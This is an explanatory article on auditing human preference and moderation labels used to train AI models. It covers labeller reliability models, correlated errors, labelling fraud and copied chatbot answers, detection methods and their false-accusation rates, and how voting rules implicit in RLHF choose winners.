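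β has no natural unit. Doubling everyone's β and halving all the scores produces exactly the same predictions, so the number can only compare labellers within one project. It is also a single number for all subjects, and a person may judge code well and medical advice badly. Liu and colleagues describe extensions in which β varies with the type of prompt or the labeller's background.

### Reliability-aware alignment

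Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used Dawid and Skene's method to train chatbots. They treated each comparison as having one of three hidden labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A labeller's reliability score is the average of the three correct-answer probabilities in their error table. The researchers dropped comparisons that the method classed as ties and weighted the rest by the strength of agreement among reliable labellers.

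To calculate the weight, they first find the reliability-weighted share of votes for each answer, ignoring votes for a tie. They then compute the entropy H of that split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s = 1 − H and the tuning constant λ determines how sharply the weight rises with agreement. If λ = 1 and five labellers are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

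The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The table gives win rates for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. The rates for AlpacaEval 2 include a correction for answer length. The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
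|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.28% | 36.90% |
| All labellers count equally | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| The same, without low-confidence comparisons | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Both | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. Across two models, two datasets, three training techniques and three measures, the full method did better in 32 of 36 comparisons. Fifteen improvements were statistically significant, and ten of those involved SimPO, a training technique that did very badly on the second dataset without the new method. The method raised Llama's Arena-Hard score with SimPO on that dataset from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it achieved with no preference training.

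The reason the method helps is less clear. It classed 29% of the comparisons in MultiPref as ties, up from 12% under equal voting, so the model trained on fewer disputed pairs. Removing the comparisons that labellers were unsure about helped less. That is some evidence for the reliability estimates, but a simpler rule that dropped narrow votes might have produced much of the benefit.

An auditor should be careful about using these scores to judge individuals. The average in MultiPref was 0.646, and some people scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that the very low scores came mainly from people who had labelled few comparisons, so a site that dismissed its lowest scorers would mostly dismiss newcomers. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify labellers, so the researchers used each vote's position in the list instead, which means "Labeller 3" is whoever came third. Training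 still improved, but an auditor couldn't use those scores to assess a person.

### When several labellers make the same mistake

Everything so far assumes that, given the true label, labellers make mistakes independently of one another. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that this assumption lets the model multiply the labellers' probabilities together. It easily fails when labellers misread the same ambiguous instructions in the same way.

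In a variation on the case of Ana, Ben and Cal, everyone's accuracy is the same as before, but Ben and Cal learned the rules from the same bad example. They now agree on 90% of posts, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 35%. Ana still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. Putting these agreement rates into the calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 59% for Ana and 95% each for Ben and Cal. The estimates are wrong because the calculation counts Ben and Cal's shared errors as evidence that they are accurate, and Ana's disagreement with those errors as evidence that she is not.

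If the two labels are equally common and Ana then votes "harmful" while the others vote "harmless", the method puts the probability of "harmful" at 0.4%, when the correct figure is 85%. The wrong answer also fits the votes perfectly. Three labellers choosing between two labels can produce eight vote patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The full model uses all seven to estimate its seven unknowns, a base rate and two error rates per person, so none are left over to test it.

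Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that knowing everyone's accuracy isn't enough to prevent this. In one example with three judges, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near-certainty, even though it has the correct error rates for each judge. They also prove that in some situations where every judge is better than chance, such a method still gets a fixed proportion of labels wrong however many judges vote, because the judges sometimes err together.

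Human labellers do share errors. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (Chu, Ma and Wang, 2020) reports that 61.0% of labellers in an image dataset mistook a street for the category "inside city", and 63.6% of those in a music dataset labelled metal as rock. These are percentages of labellers, not of the votes on any one picture or song, so they don't show how often the majority was wrong. To account for shared errors, Chu and colleagues' model has one error table common to all labellers as well as a separate one for each labeller.

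### How many independent judgments there really are

If n labellers' judgments are correlated, the vote contains less information than n separate opinions. The effective number of independent judgments is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judgments of any two labellers. To test for shared mistakes, an auditor should calculate r from the labellers' errors, since two perfect labellers also give matching answers. Five labellers with r = 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent labellers. Hiring more people soon adds little, because the result cannot exceed 1/r. Fifty labellers at the same r still count as fewer than two.

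The clearest measurements involve AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than the majority vote, although it did slightly better on another of the four datasets.

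Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That is better than the result for the AI judges, but probably too optimistic for a real team, because the calculation draws labels at random from 100 people's answers. It accounts for items that mislead many people, but not for the effects of sharing a trainer or an office.

The effective number is easy to misread. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges with an error correlation of 0.21 had an effective number of 3.5. They warn that this number doesn't predict the accuracy of the majority vote or mean that fewer judges could replace the ten. In their experiments, when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

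The moderation site could run two checks. If the same five people vote on many posts, their votes give 31 independent numbers and the model has only 11 unknowns, so the auditor can see whether any pair agrees more often than the model predicts. But this check won't detect a mistake that all five share. For that, Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of items with trusted answers, which would show who is wrong and whether they are wrong on the same items. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after about 200 items.

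### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions are another possible source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work may shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. They predict that people under sustained strain will favour answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate it unconditionally and put off practical advice. The paper presents a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no evidence that such a shift has happened in any company's data.

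Suppose people make a share f of judgments in the altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring one answer by δ. The overall preference then moves by f × δ. If 20% of judgments come from strained labellers and strain adds 15 percentage points, a preference that would have been 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this 3-point shift, even if the labellers never influence one another.

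Correlation between labellers also makes the shift harder to measure, though it doesn't make it larger. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers.

A reward model that fits the 53% exactly would give the favoured answer an extra 0.12 points. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ here is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. This calculation assumes perfect optimisation, and it uses illustrative values for f, δ and the correlation, which nobody has measured.

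The evidence that labellers work under strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see a lot of violent material with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Those workers could also be under strain if they do moderation or safety labelling as well, or if the prompts they see concern abuse or suicide.

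Their audit protocol tests finished models with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses per prompt from every model. Software measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much it validates compared with how much it redirects. The hypothesis predicts a distinctive pattern on distressing prompts and little change on neutral ones.

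This could not establish the cause, since a company might have designed its chatbot to be warm. The planned pilot is even less directly connected to the labellers. It compares three training stages of one open model, and another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for part of that training. The paper therefore describes the pilot as a test of the measuring instrument.

An auditor with access to labelling records could test the idea more directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session or change as a labeller's recent share of distressing prompts rises. The hypothesis loses support if the drift disappears after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The moderation site could go further by repeating some comparisons at the start and end of shifts and assigning the distressing material at random. Dawid and Skene's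 method would not help here because, if most labellers shifted together, it would treat the shifted preference as the truth and give the lowest scores to the people who hadn't changed.

### Disputes over values

Assuming a hidden true label makes sense for judging whether something is a threat or a date is wrong, but much less for judging whether a joke about religion goes too far.

Suppose ten labellers agree on every post except certain jokes, which seven always call harmless and three always call harmful. Dawid and Skene's method, starting from the majority vote, labels the jokes harmless with a probability of almost 1. If these jokes make up a fifth of the posts it labels harmless, it estimates the three dissenters' false alarm rate at 20%. With 1,000 labellers split in the same proportions, the probability would again be almost 1, even though 30% of them would still disagree. The method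 estimates how likely a label is to be the hidden correct answer, given the model, and not how many people hold each view.

The preference parameter, β, has the same weakness. It will be near zero or negative for someone who always prefers the shorter answer in a group that prefers thorough ones, but also for someone who clicks at random or has no real preference to report, like some of the raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

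Huang and colleagues describe their hidden preference as a statistical summary that isn't meant to impose one correct answer. But their training procedure marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, so the chatbot learns from the chosen answer as if it were correct. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several interpretations are valid, the way developers combine the votes determines which ones the model is trained on.

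Liu and colleagues frame the statistical question as a choice of what to estimate: an average preference, one for each group, one for each user, or a compromise that works across groups. The site has to make that choice before it can call anyone unreliable. If it wants to know what its users find offensive, the three dissenters are reporting their own views accurately, and an auditor should ask why their scores count against them.

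## Detecting guesswork, copied AI answers and fraud

A labeller who often disagrees with colleagues may hold different values or may not be reading the posts. Close agreement is ambiguous too, because five labellers who all ask the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly. An account with an excellent record may belong to one person while someone else does the work.

### Spam and traded accounts

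The best-known case concerns Scale AI, a large American labelling company in which Meta bought a 49% stake. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", Scale's programme for training Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the magazine's findings, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Scale was supposed to staff the programme with subject experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors filled it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some came back after a ban by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former manager said that nobody checked the degrees that clients required, and that the team assigning the work once put 800 spammers into the manager's group.

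Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts may be partly right. The documents are good evidence that spam entered the programme, but they don't show how much of it reached Google. To find out, an auditor would have to trace the work of known spammers into the delivered data.

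Some of Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This excludes every honest worker in those countries, and a determined spammer can use an account from another country.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the market for such accounts. Outlier, Scale's labelling platform, pays more in rich countries, so a Spanish or Canadian account is valuable to someone in Kenya. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the resident's name. He used a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Outlier sent a confirmation code to the Spanish phone and asked for photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. The man said he got ten accounts ready for work every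 day.

Other people rent accounts. When the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to whoever did the work, one Kenyan replied that a Canadian account owner already gave him 50%. The number of advertisements isn't a good guide to the number of traded accounts, because some sellers are swindlers. The reporters paid one $100 and never received an account. Outlier catches some traders, including one who said it had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why.

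A rented account can still produce good labels, since a good mathematician in Nairobi may well do better work than the account's owner in Toronto. But the organisation no longer knows who is seeing its data, and the account's reliability record no longer describes one person. If three people share a login, a score of 80% on known-answer items could be the average of two careful labellers who score 95% and one who guesses and scores 50%.

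Copied AI answers also remain a problem at the largest developers. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that people used AI "all the time" and were constantly being fired for it. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies described choosing between answers at random, or picking the worst one to sabotage the training.

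### How common undisclosed AI use is

Nobody knows what share of labellers copy AI answers today. The most familiar estimate, from 2023, is that 30–40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used language models to write summaries. That estimate covers one kind of task on one platform, soon after ChatGPT appeared. In a later study, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions.

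For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had observed AI use at least once. The share of workers who use AI could be much higher or lower. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had observed it. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that less experienced researchers overlook AI use, although experienced researchers have also run more studies and had more chances to see it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which did not forbid it.

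The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions to identify AI use. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from different workers, and 14 had seen leftover formatting marks. Only five used automated detectors. Nine had the clearest evidence available because workers told them they had used AI.

Nearly all of them (41) had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions:

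- 21 warned workers about AI use.
- 19 included attention checks.
- 10 disabled copying and pasting.
- 6 added CAPTCHA tasks.

Warnings and attention checks are fairly weak defenses against copied AI answers. A warning may give people the idea of using a chatbot, and an attention check tests whether someone has read the instructions, which a chatbot does well.

Researchers differed in how they handled suspect answers and the workers who submitted them. Twenty-five excluded the answers, while six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, but 13 took no action against anyone. A worker could therefore lose their account for behaviour that went unpunished in another study.

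Workers also have different ideas of what counts as prohibited AI use. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays a New Scientist report in which one AI trainer, "Carol", said she was terrified of losing her income and began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines. After that, it became easier to put everything through it. A rule of only "do not use AI" leaves unclear whether spelling checkers or translation tools count. The rule also has to distinguish hidden use from suggestions that the organisation itself shows the labeller.

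### What the usual checks catch and whom they accuse

Guesswork is the easiest of these problems to detect. Someone who picks at random between two labels gets about half the known-answer items wrong and answers repeated questions inconsistently. But a worker who copies a capable chatbot may pass both tests more easily than an honest colleague, so organisations look for other signs of copying.

**Identity.** Platforms link each account to a phone number, an ID document, tax details and a payment account. These links make it harder for a banned person to return, but they mostly establish who opened the account. Repeated face checks come closer to establishing who is working, though an owner can pass the check and then let someone else do the work. Location checks can flag an honest labeller who uses an ordinary VPN for privacy, yet miss an account trader who uses a residential proxy. Two honest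 labellers who share a flat may look like one person with two accounts. Face checks also intrude on everyone's privacy. The privacy group noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces the group's five complaints against Scale AI in four EU countries, partly over biometric verification.

Velutharambath and colleagues consider very fast work a robust sign of low effort, whether or not AI is involved. But someone copying AI answers can leave the page open for a minute before responding, and an experienced moderator may recognise a common spam message at once. The threshold for flagging fast work should therefore depend on the post's length and on how quickly accurate labellers handle similar posts.

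An auditor should also check whether the organisation rewards haste. According to a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows about seven minutes per task without sleep, and less than five with eight hours of sleep. If the tasks normally take ten minutes, the bonus encourages workers to take shortcuts.

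A 300-word explanation pasted in all at once looks suspicious, as does a session with no pauses or corrections. The complaints against Scale describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that they could reconstruct a video of the whole session from the resulting file. Scale calls the claims unfounded. It says it uses standard tools to verify identity and prevent fraud, discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

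Even such detailed records don't prove where an answer came from. A labeller can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retype it. An honest labeller may write an answer in a word processor and paste it in, or dictate it because typing hurts. If the task is only to click "harmful" or "harmless", there is no typing to examine.

Screenshots have a similar weakness. "Bob", one of the trainers in the New Scientist report, used AI himself before his employer promoted him to catch others doing so. In screenshots, he found ChatGPT open in other tabs and folders whose names revealed the AI use. A folder of copied answers is strong evidence, but an open tab could be unrelated to the work.

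**Text detectors** estimate whether a model wrote a passage, and companies disagree about using them. Scale's supervisors were advised to use one, ZeroGPT, during the Google programme. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) still lists a check for how likely it is that a model wrote a response, alongside checks for unusual behaviour and gibberish. But a document Cox obtained, meant for reviewers on an OpenAI project, forbids all AI detectors as unreliable. The research that Velutharambath and colleagues review supports the ban. It shows that detectors get much worse when someone paraphrases the text or the subject is unfamiliar, and worse still when a person and a model wrote the text together. Another trainer in the New Scientist report said she told the chatbot to avoid its usual habits.

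Human suspicion isn't obviously better. The reviewers on the OpenAI project look for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation and fast work, and the document's advice is to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." This is sensible, but a person who naturally writes formal, repetitive prose can show several of the clues at once. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because this would help cheats hide, but then an innocent contractor can't point out the mistake either. One contractor told Cox that reviewers often post examples and ask colleagues whether they are AI, and that colleagues usually say yes. Unless somebody later establishes whether the examples were AI, these discussions can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

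**Duplicate answers.** Identical paragraphs from several accounts suggest a shared answer sheet, a popular chatbot or one person with many logins. Labellers can avoid an exact match by asking the chatbot to rephrase its answer. Honest labellers can also produce duplicates when they quote the rule or write something short, like "threatens a named user".

For clicks, shared mistakes are again more informative than shared answers. Suppose two labellers each miss five of the same 50 known-answer items. If all items are equally hard and the labellers work separately, the chance that they miss the same five is about one in 2.1 million. Real items differ in difficulty, though, so an auditor must first check how many other people missed those five.

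### Scoring agreement without an answer key

Peer prediction methods score people by how well their answers predict other people's, without needing to know the correct answers. The simplest version counts raw agreement, so someone who always clicks "harmless" can do well.

A better version, called correlated agreement, measures how often a labeller agrees with a peer about the same post, then subtracts how often the labeller's verdict on one post matches the peer's on another. Someone who always clicks "harmless" matches the peer equally often in both cases and scores zero.

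This scoring method still rewards people who copy the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot calls half of all posts harmful. Two copiers' labels match 100% of the time when they label the same post and 50% of the time when they label different posts, so they score 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If two honest labellers match 80% and 50% of the time, they score 0.3.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, remove the part of the agreement that the chatbot explains. The organisation asks a chatbot to label the posts and sorts them by its answer. It then compares labellers only within each group. For two labels, where honest labellers tend to agree, the score is:

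score = Σ_k P(AI answers k) × [agreement on the same post − agreement on different posts, among posts where the AI answers k]

Among the posts that the AI calls harmful, a peer might call 70% harmful, while someone who copies the AI calls all of them harmful. The copier's answers match the peer's 70% of the time when both answers are about the same post, but also 70% of the time when they are about different posts, so the copier scores zero.

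An honest labeller also says "harmful" for 70% of these posts, but bases each verdict on the post itself. The two would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of posts by chance. They agree on 80%, so the score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The table also includes someone who clicks at random and a saboteur who reads each post and gives the opposite of the honest verdict.

| Labeller | Agreement on the same post | Agreement on different posts | Score |
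|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Says "harmful" at random, 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Judges honestly | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Reverses the honest verdict | 20% | 42% | −0.22 |

The organisation repeats the calculation for the posts the AI calls harmless and averages the results, weighted by group size. When there are more than two possible answers, it first uses the data to find which pairs of answers occur together more often than expected by chance, and counts those pairs as agreement.

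### The assumptions behind the method

The method treats the questions as statistically alike and, to make the best use of limited data, treats the labellers as alike too. It also assumes that the organisation wants careful human judgment, and that an honest person's answer is related to the chatbot's only because both depend on the truth.

To guard against every possible form of cheating, the organisation's sample of AI answers has to explain nearly all the agreement between different cheats' AI answers, and nearly all the connection between those answers and the truth. This assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues tested it by asking each of five models every question three times, and it generally failed. Even separate runs of the same model had something in common that a third run didn't explain.

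A weaker assumption is enough for "naive cheating", in which a labeller answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. Once the organisation accounts for its own AI answers, two honest people only have to agree more strongly than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest person do. Suppose that, on posts the site's chatbot labels harmful, two copiers' chatbots each label 90% harmful and agree with each other on 96%. Chance agreement is 82%, so the copiers score 0.14 (0.96 − 0.82), which is above zero but below the honest score of 0.22.

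This weaker condition generally held when the organisation and the cheats used the same model, but it is less certain to hold when they use different ones. The models tested were also old and often small by current standards, with GPT-4 the strongest. In one dataset, GPT-4's answers already tracked human answers more closely than two experts' answers tracked each other, though this was no longer true once the researchers accounted for a second set of GPT-4 answers. A newer model might reproduce more of what honest people's answers have in common, which would shrink the difference the method relies on.

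### Results with simulated cheats

Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheats. They treated the original labellers as honest and replaced some of them with three kinds of cheat: workers who copied an AI on every question, workers who guessed, and workers who gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the workforce.

One dataset contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other contained comparisons of chatbot answers and appears to be MultiPref, which Huang and colleagues also used. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original labeller scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A tenth of runs fell at or below the number in brackets.

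| Task | Dawid and Skene's method | Correlated agreement | Method of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

On the comments, the new method was only slightly better on average than ordinary correlated agreement. Its advantage was large on chatbot preferences, where both older methods did worse than chance in their worst runs, tending to rank cheats above honest people. This reflects the weakness described earlier, that Dawid and Skene's method counts shared errors as accuracy.

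The older methods often do better when nobody copies an AI and the only cheats are people who guess or favour one label. But an organisation rarely knows which kind of cheat it has, so it is useful that the new method performs consistently across them. The new method can also be fairly cheap, because in most cases AI answers for half the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and a fifth was sometimes enough.

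These figures are probably optimistic for a working site, because GPT-4 supplied both the cheats' answers and the answers used to detect them. The simulated copiers also copied every answer, which makes them easier to detect than someone who copies only when tired.

### Cheating that the score misses

If the honest labeller from the worked case starts copying the AI on 30% of posts, the expected score falls from 0.22 to about 0.15. Random variation could easily hide this drop. Workers in the comments dataset labelled 73 items on average. If the site compares a labeller with one peer on each of 73 posts, chance alone can move an 80% agreement rate by about nine percentage points in either direction.

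More deliberate cheats can combine their own judgement with a chatbot's on every question. For example, a labeller might read each post and answer "harmful" if either they or the chatbot thinks so. Zhang and colleagues prove that two people who do this can sometimes score higher than they would by being honest, if the organisation's AI sample doesn't explain all the agreement between their chatbots. The researchers consider such strategies impractical for ordinary workers, since the labeller has to do the honest work first. That seems right for someone who wants to save time, but a labeller like Carol, who forms a view and then lets a chatbot correct it, is also combining the two.

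The method can also reward the account traders. If one person labels the same posts through five accounts, the accounts will agree with one another for reasons that the AI's answers don't explain. The same is true of a group that shares an answer sheet written by a person. So the site has to look for duplicate accounts before it calculates the scores.

Honest people can score badly too. In the simulations, some of the original labellers scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these labellers may have actually cheated, while others may have received unusually difficult questions. A labeller who independently reaches the AI's verdict on every post gets zero, because the method measures what someone adds to the AI's answer rather than where their answer came from. A labeller whose values differ from most colleagues' will agree with them less often, however carefully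 they read.

### Measuring false accusations

To judge how likely it is that a flagged labeller cheated, an auditor needs to know how common cheating is as well as how accurate the check is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labellers copy AI answers, and a check flags 80% of copiers and 5% of honest labellers. It flags 80 copiers and 45 honest labellers, so 36% of those flagged are innocent. If only 20 labellers copy, the same check flags 16 copiers and 49 honest labellers, so about three-quarters of those flagged are innocent.

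Requiring two checks to agree prevents fewer false flags when the same harmless behaviour can trigger both. For example, a labeller who drafts explanations elsewhere and pastes them in may set off both the timing check and the pasting check. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest people, both will flag only 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but more if the mistakes share a cause.

An organisation's own figures often can't reveal these errors. Mercor, a company that hires contractors for OpenAI projects, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. A count of these removals would not show how many were mistaken. Scale says that AI developers accept 97% of its data on first delivery, but they may accept well-written AI answers without knowing their source.

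The moderation site could measure the error rate directly. It could pay some labellers to work in a supervised room without a chatbot, ask others to use one, and mix both sets of work into the investigators' cases without telling the investigators which is which. The supervised group should include very fast workers, people writing in a second language and people who dictate, and the site should calculate a separate error rate for each. If the investigators accuse none of 200 supervised labellers, the actual rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, 150 people would be falsely accused on a project with ten thousand honest contractors.

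With error rates like these, a suspicious score is a better reason to investigate a labeller than to dismiss them. The site could give the labeller known-answer items that careful people get right and common chatbots get wrong. Repeating a chatbot's specific mistakes on many of these items would be much stronger evidence than a fast answer or phrasing typical of a chatbot, and it would give the labeller something specific to respond to in an appeal. Such items will be harder to find as models improve, so the site would need to test the items against current chatbots before each use.

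## Checking how individual judgments are combined

Even when labellers are careful and honest, their combined judgments can misrepresent them. Suppose the moderation site is training the model that writes its removal notices, and 100 labellers rank three drafts from best to worst. Draft A is one blunt sentence, B quotes the rule, and C quotes the rule and adds a long apology. Sixty labellers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

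If the site holds a vote on each pair, A wins, because it beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The site could instead give a notice two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third, and compare the averages. A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so B wins. Voting theorists call this rule, which ranks by average position, the Borda count.

Either A or B is a defensible winner, because most people prefer A to B, but 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. This is a problem for an auditor because the people who run the site may have adopted one of these rules without knowing it.

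### How preference training picks the winner

Standard RLHF would pick B, which beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, an average of 70%. A beats each of the other two 60% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when labellers' choices depend on something missing from the training data, such as who they are, the usual formula ranks answers by Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by average win rate against the other answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average win rate in the data. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted average, so the answer with the highest actual average must get the highest score.

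In this example, the best fit puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when the true figure is 40%. Hiring more labellers with the same mix of views would not correct this error.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training data are much sparser. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which discards the margins. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win and would put A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another result that RLHF does follow the majority if a single person labels each comparison. An auditor therefore has to find out how many people judged each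 pair and how the developer handled their disagreements before training.

The result also depends on which candidates are included. If the site had never drafted C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Including C makes B the winner, even though everyone prefers B to C. Adding a near-copy of A makes A the winner again. With four candidates, first place is worth three points, and if every labeller ranks the copy just below A, A averages 2.2 points and B 1.8. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models generate many paraphrases of the same answer, so the outcome can depend on how many versions are in the sample.

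Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose advice on how to afford college. The researchers propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer rather than one. An auditor can use wide ranges to spot answers that divide people, even if the data don't identify the labellers.

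### Rerunning the result

With a record of every individual judgment, including the ones the site filtered out and why, an auditor can apply other rules to the same votes. For the three notices, the results are:

| Rule | What it counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | A, by 60 to 40 |
| Copeland | Head-to-head contests won | A, with 2 wins to B's 1 |
| Kemeny | Pairwise preferences that a full ranking contradicts (fewest is best) | A, since A-B-C contradicts 80 and B-A-C contradicts 100 |
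| Borda | Average position | B, by 1.4 to 1.2 |
| Fewest last places | Last places | B, with none to A's 40 |

The rules don't all give the same winner, so the site has to explain its choice. Someone has to decide whether the site wants the notice that most people prefer or the one that the fewest people dislike, and write the decision down.

Rerunning a reward model is harder, because the rule for combining judgments is built into the training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training formulas that approximate the Copeland and Kemeny rules, so a developer could train a second reward model on the same data and compare the two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests using the properties that voting theorists study as an "audit vocabulary". One such property, which an auditor can test directly, is that adding a copy of an answer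 should not change the winner. For simple "harmful" or "harmless" labels, the auditor can compare the results of an ordinary majority, a four-fifths majority and a vote weighted by each rater's estimated reliability.

Next, the auditor can remove one contributor at a time and recompute the labels. Suppose a labeller judged 500 posts and was on the winning side of 60 votes that ended 3–2. Without that person, all 60 become ties. This may only mean that the labeller did a lot of work, so the auditor should also remove 500 votes at random and count how many labels change. The simulation in which 18.6% of harm judgments flipped did not include this comparison. The site can remove whole groups in the same way, such as everyone supplied by one contractor or trained in one session.

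The auditor can also compute the result separately for each group, but results from small groups are imprecise. If 12 of 20 labellers from a group prefer a notice, the 95% Wilson interval for that group's support runs from 39% to 78%, which includes both a clear minority and a large majority. An auditor who compares enough groups will also find a striking difference by chance, so it helps to choose the groups before seeing the results.

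None of these tests shows which result is right, so someone has to read the items whose outcome changed. Even a few changes can matter if they affect one kind of content. A different rule might change only 40 labels out of 10,000, but 35 of those 40 posts might contain the same ethnic slur.

### What filtering for agreement removes

Many labelling projects keep only the items on which labellers mostly agree. This removes careless mistakes, but it can also remove a minority's considered view.

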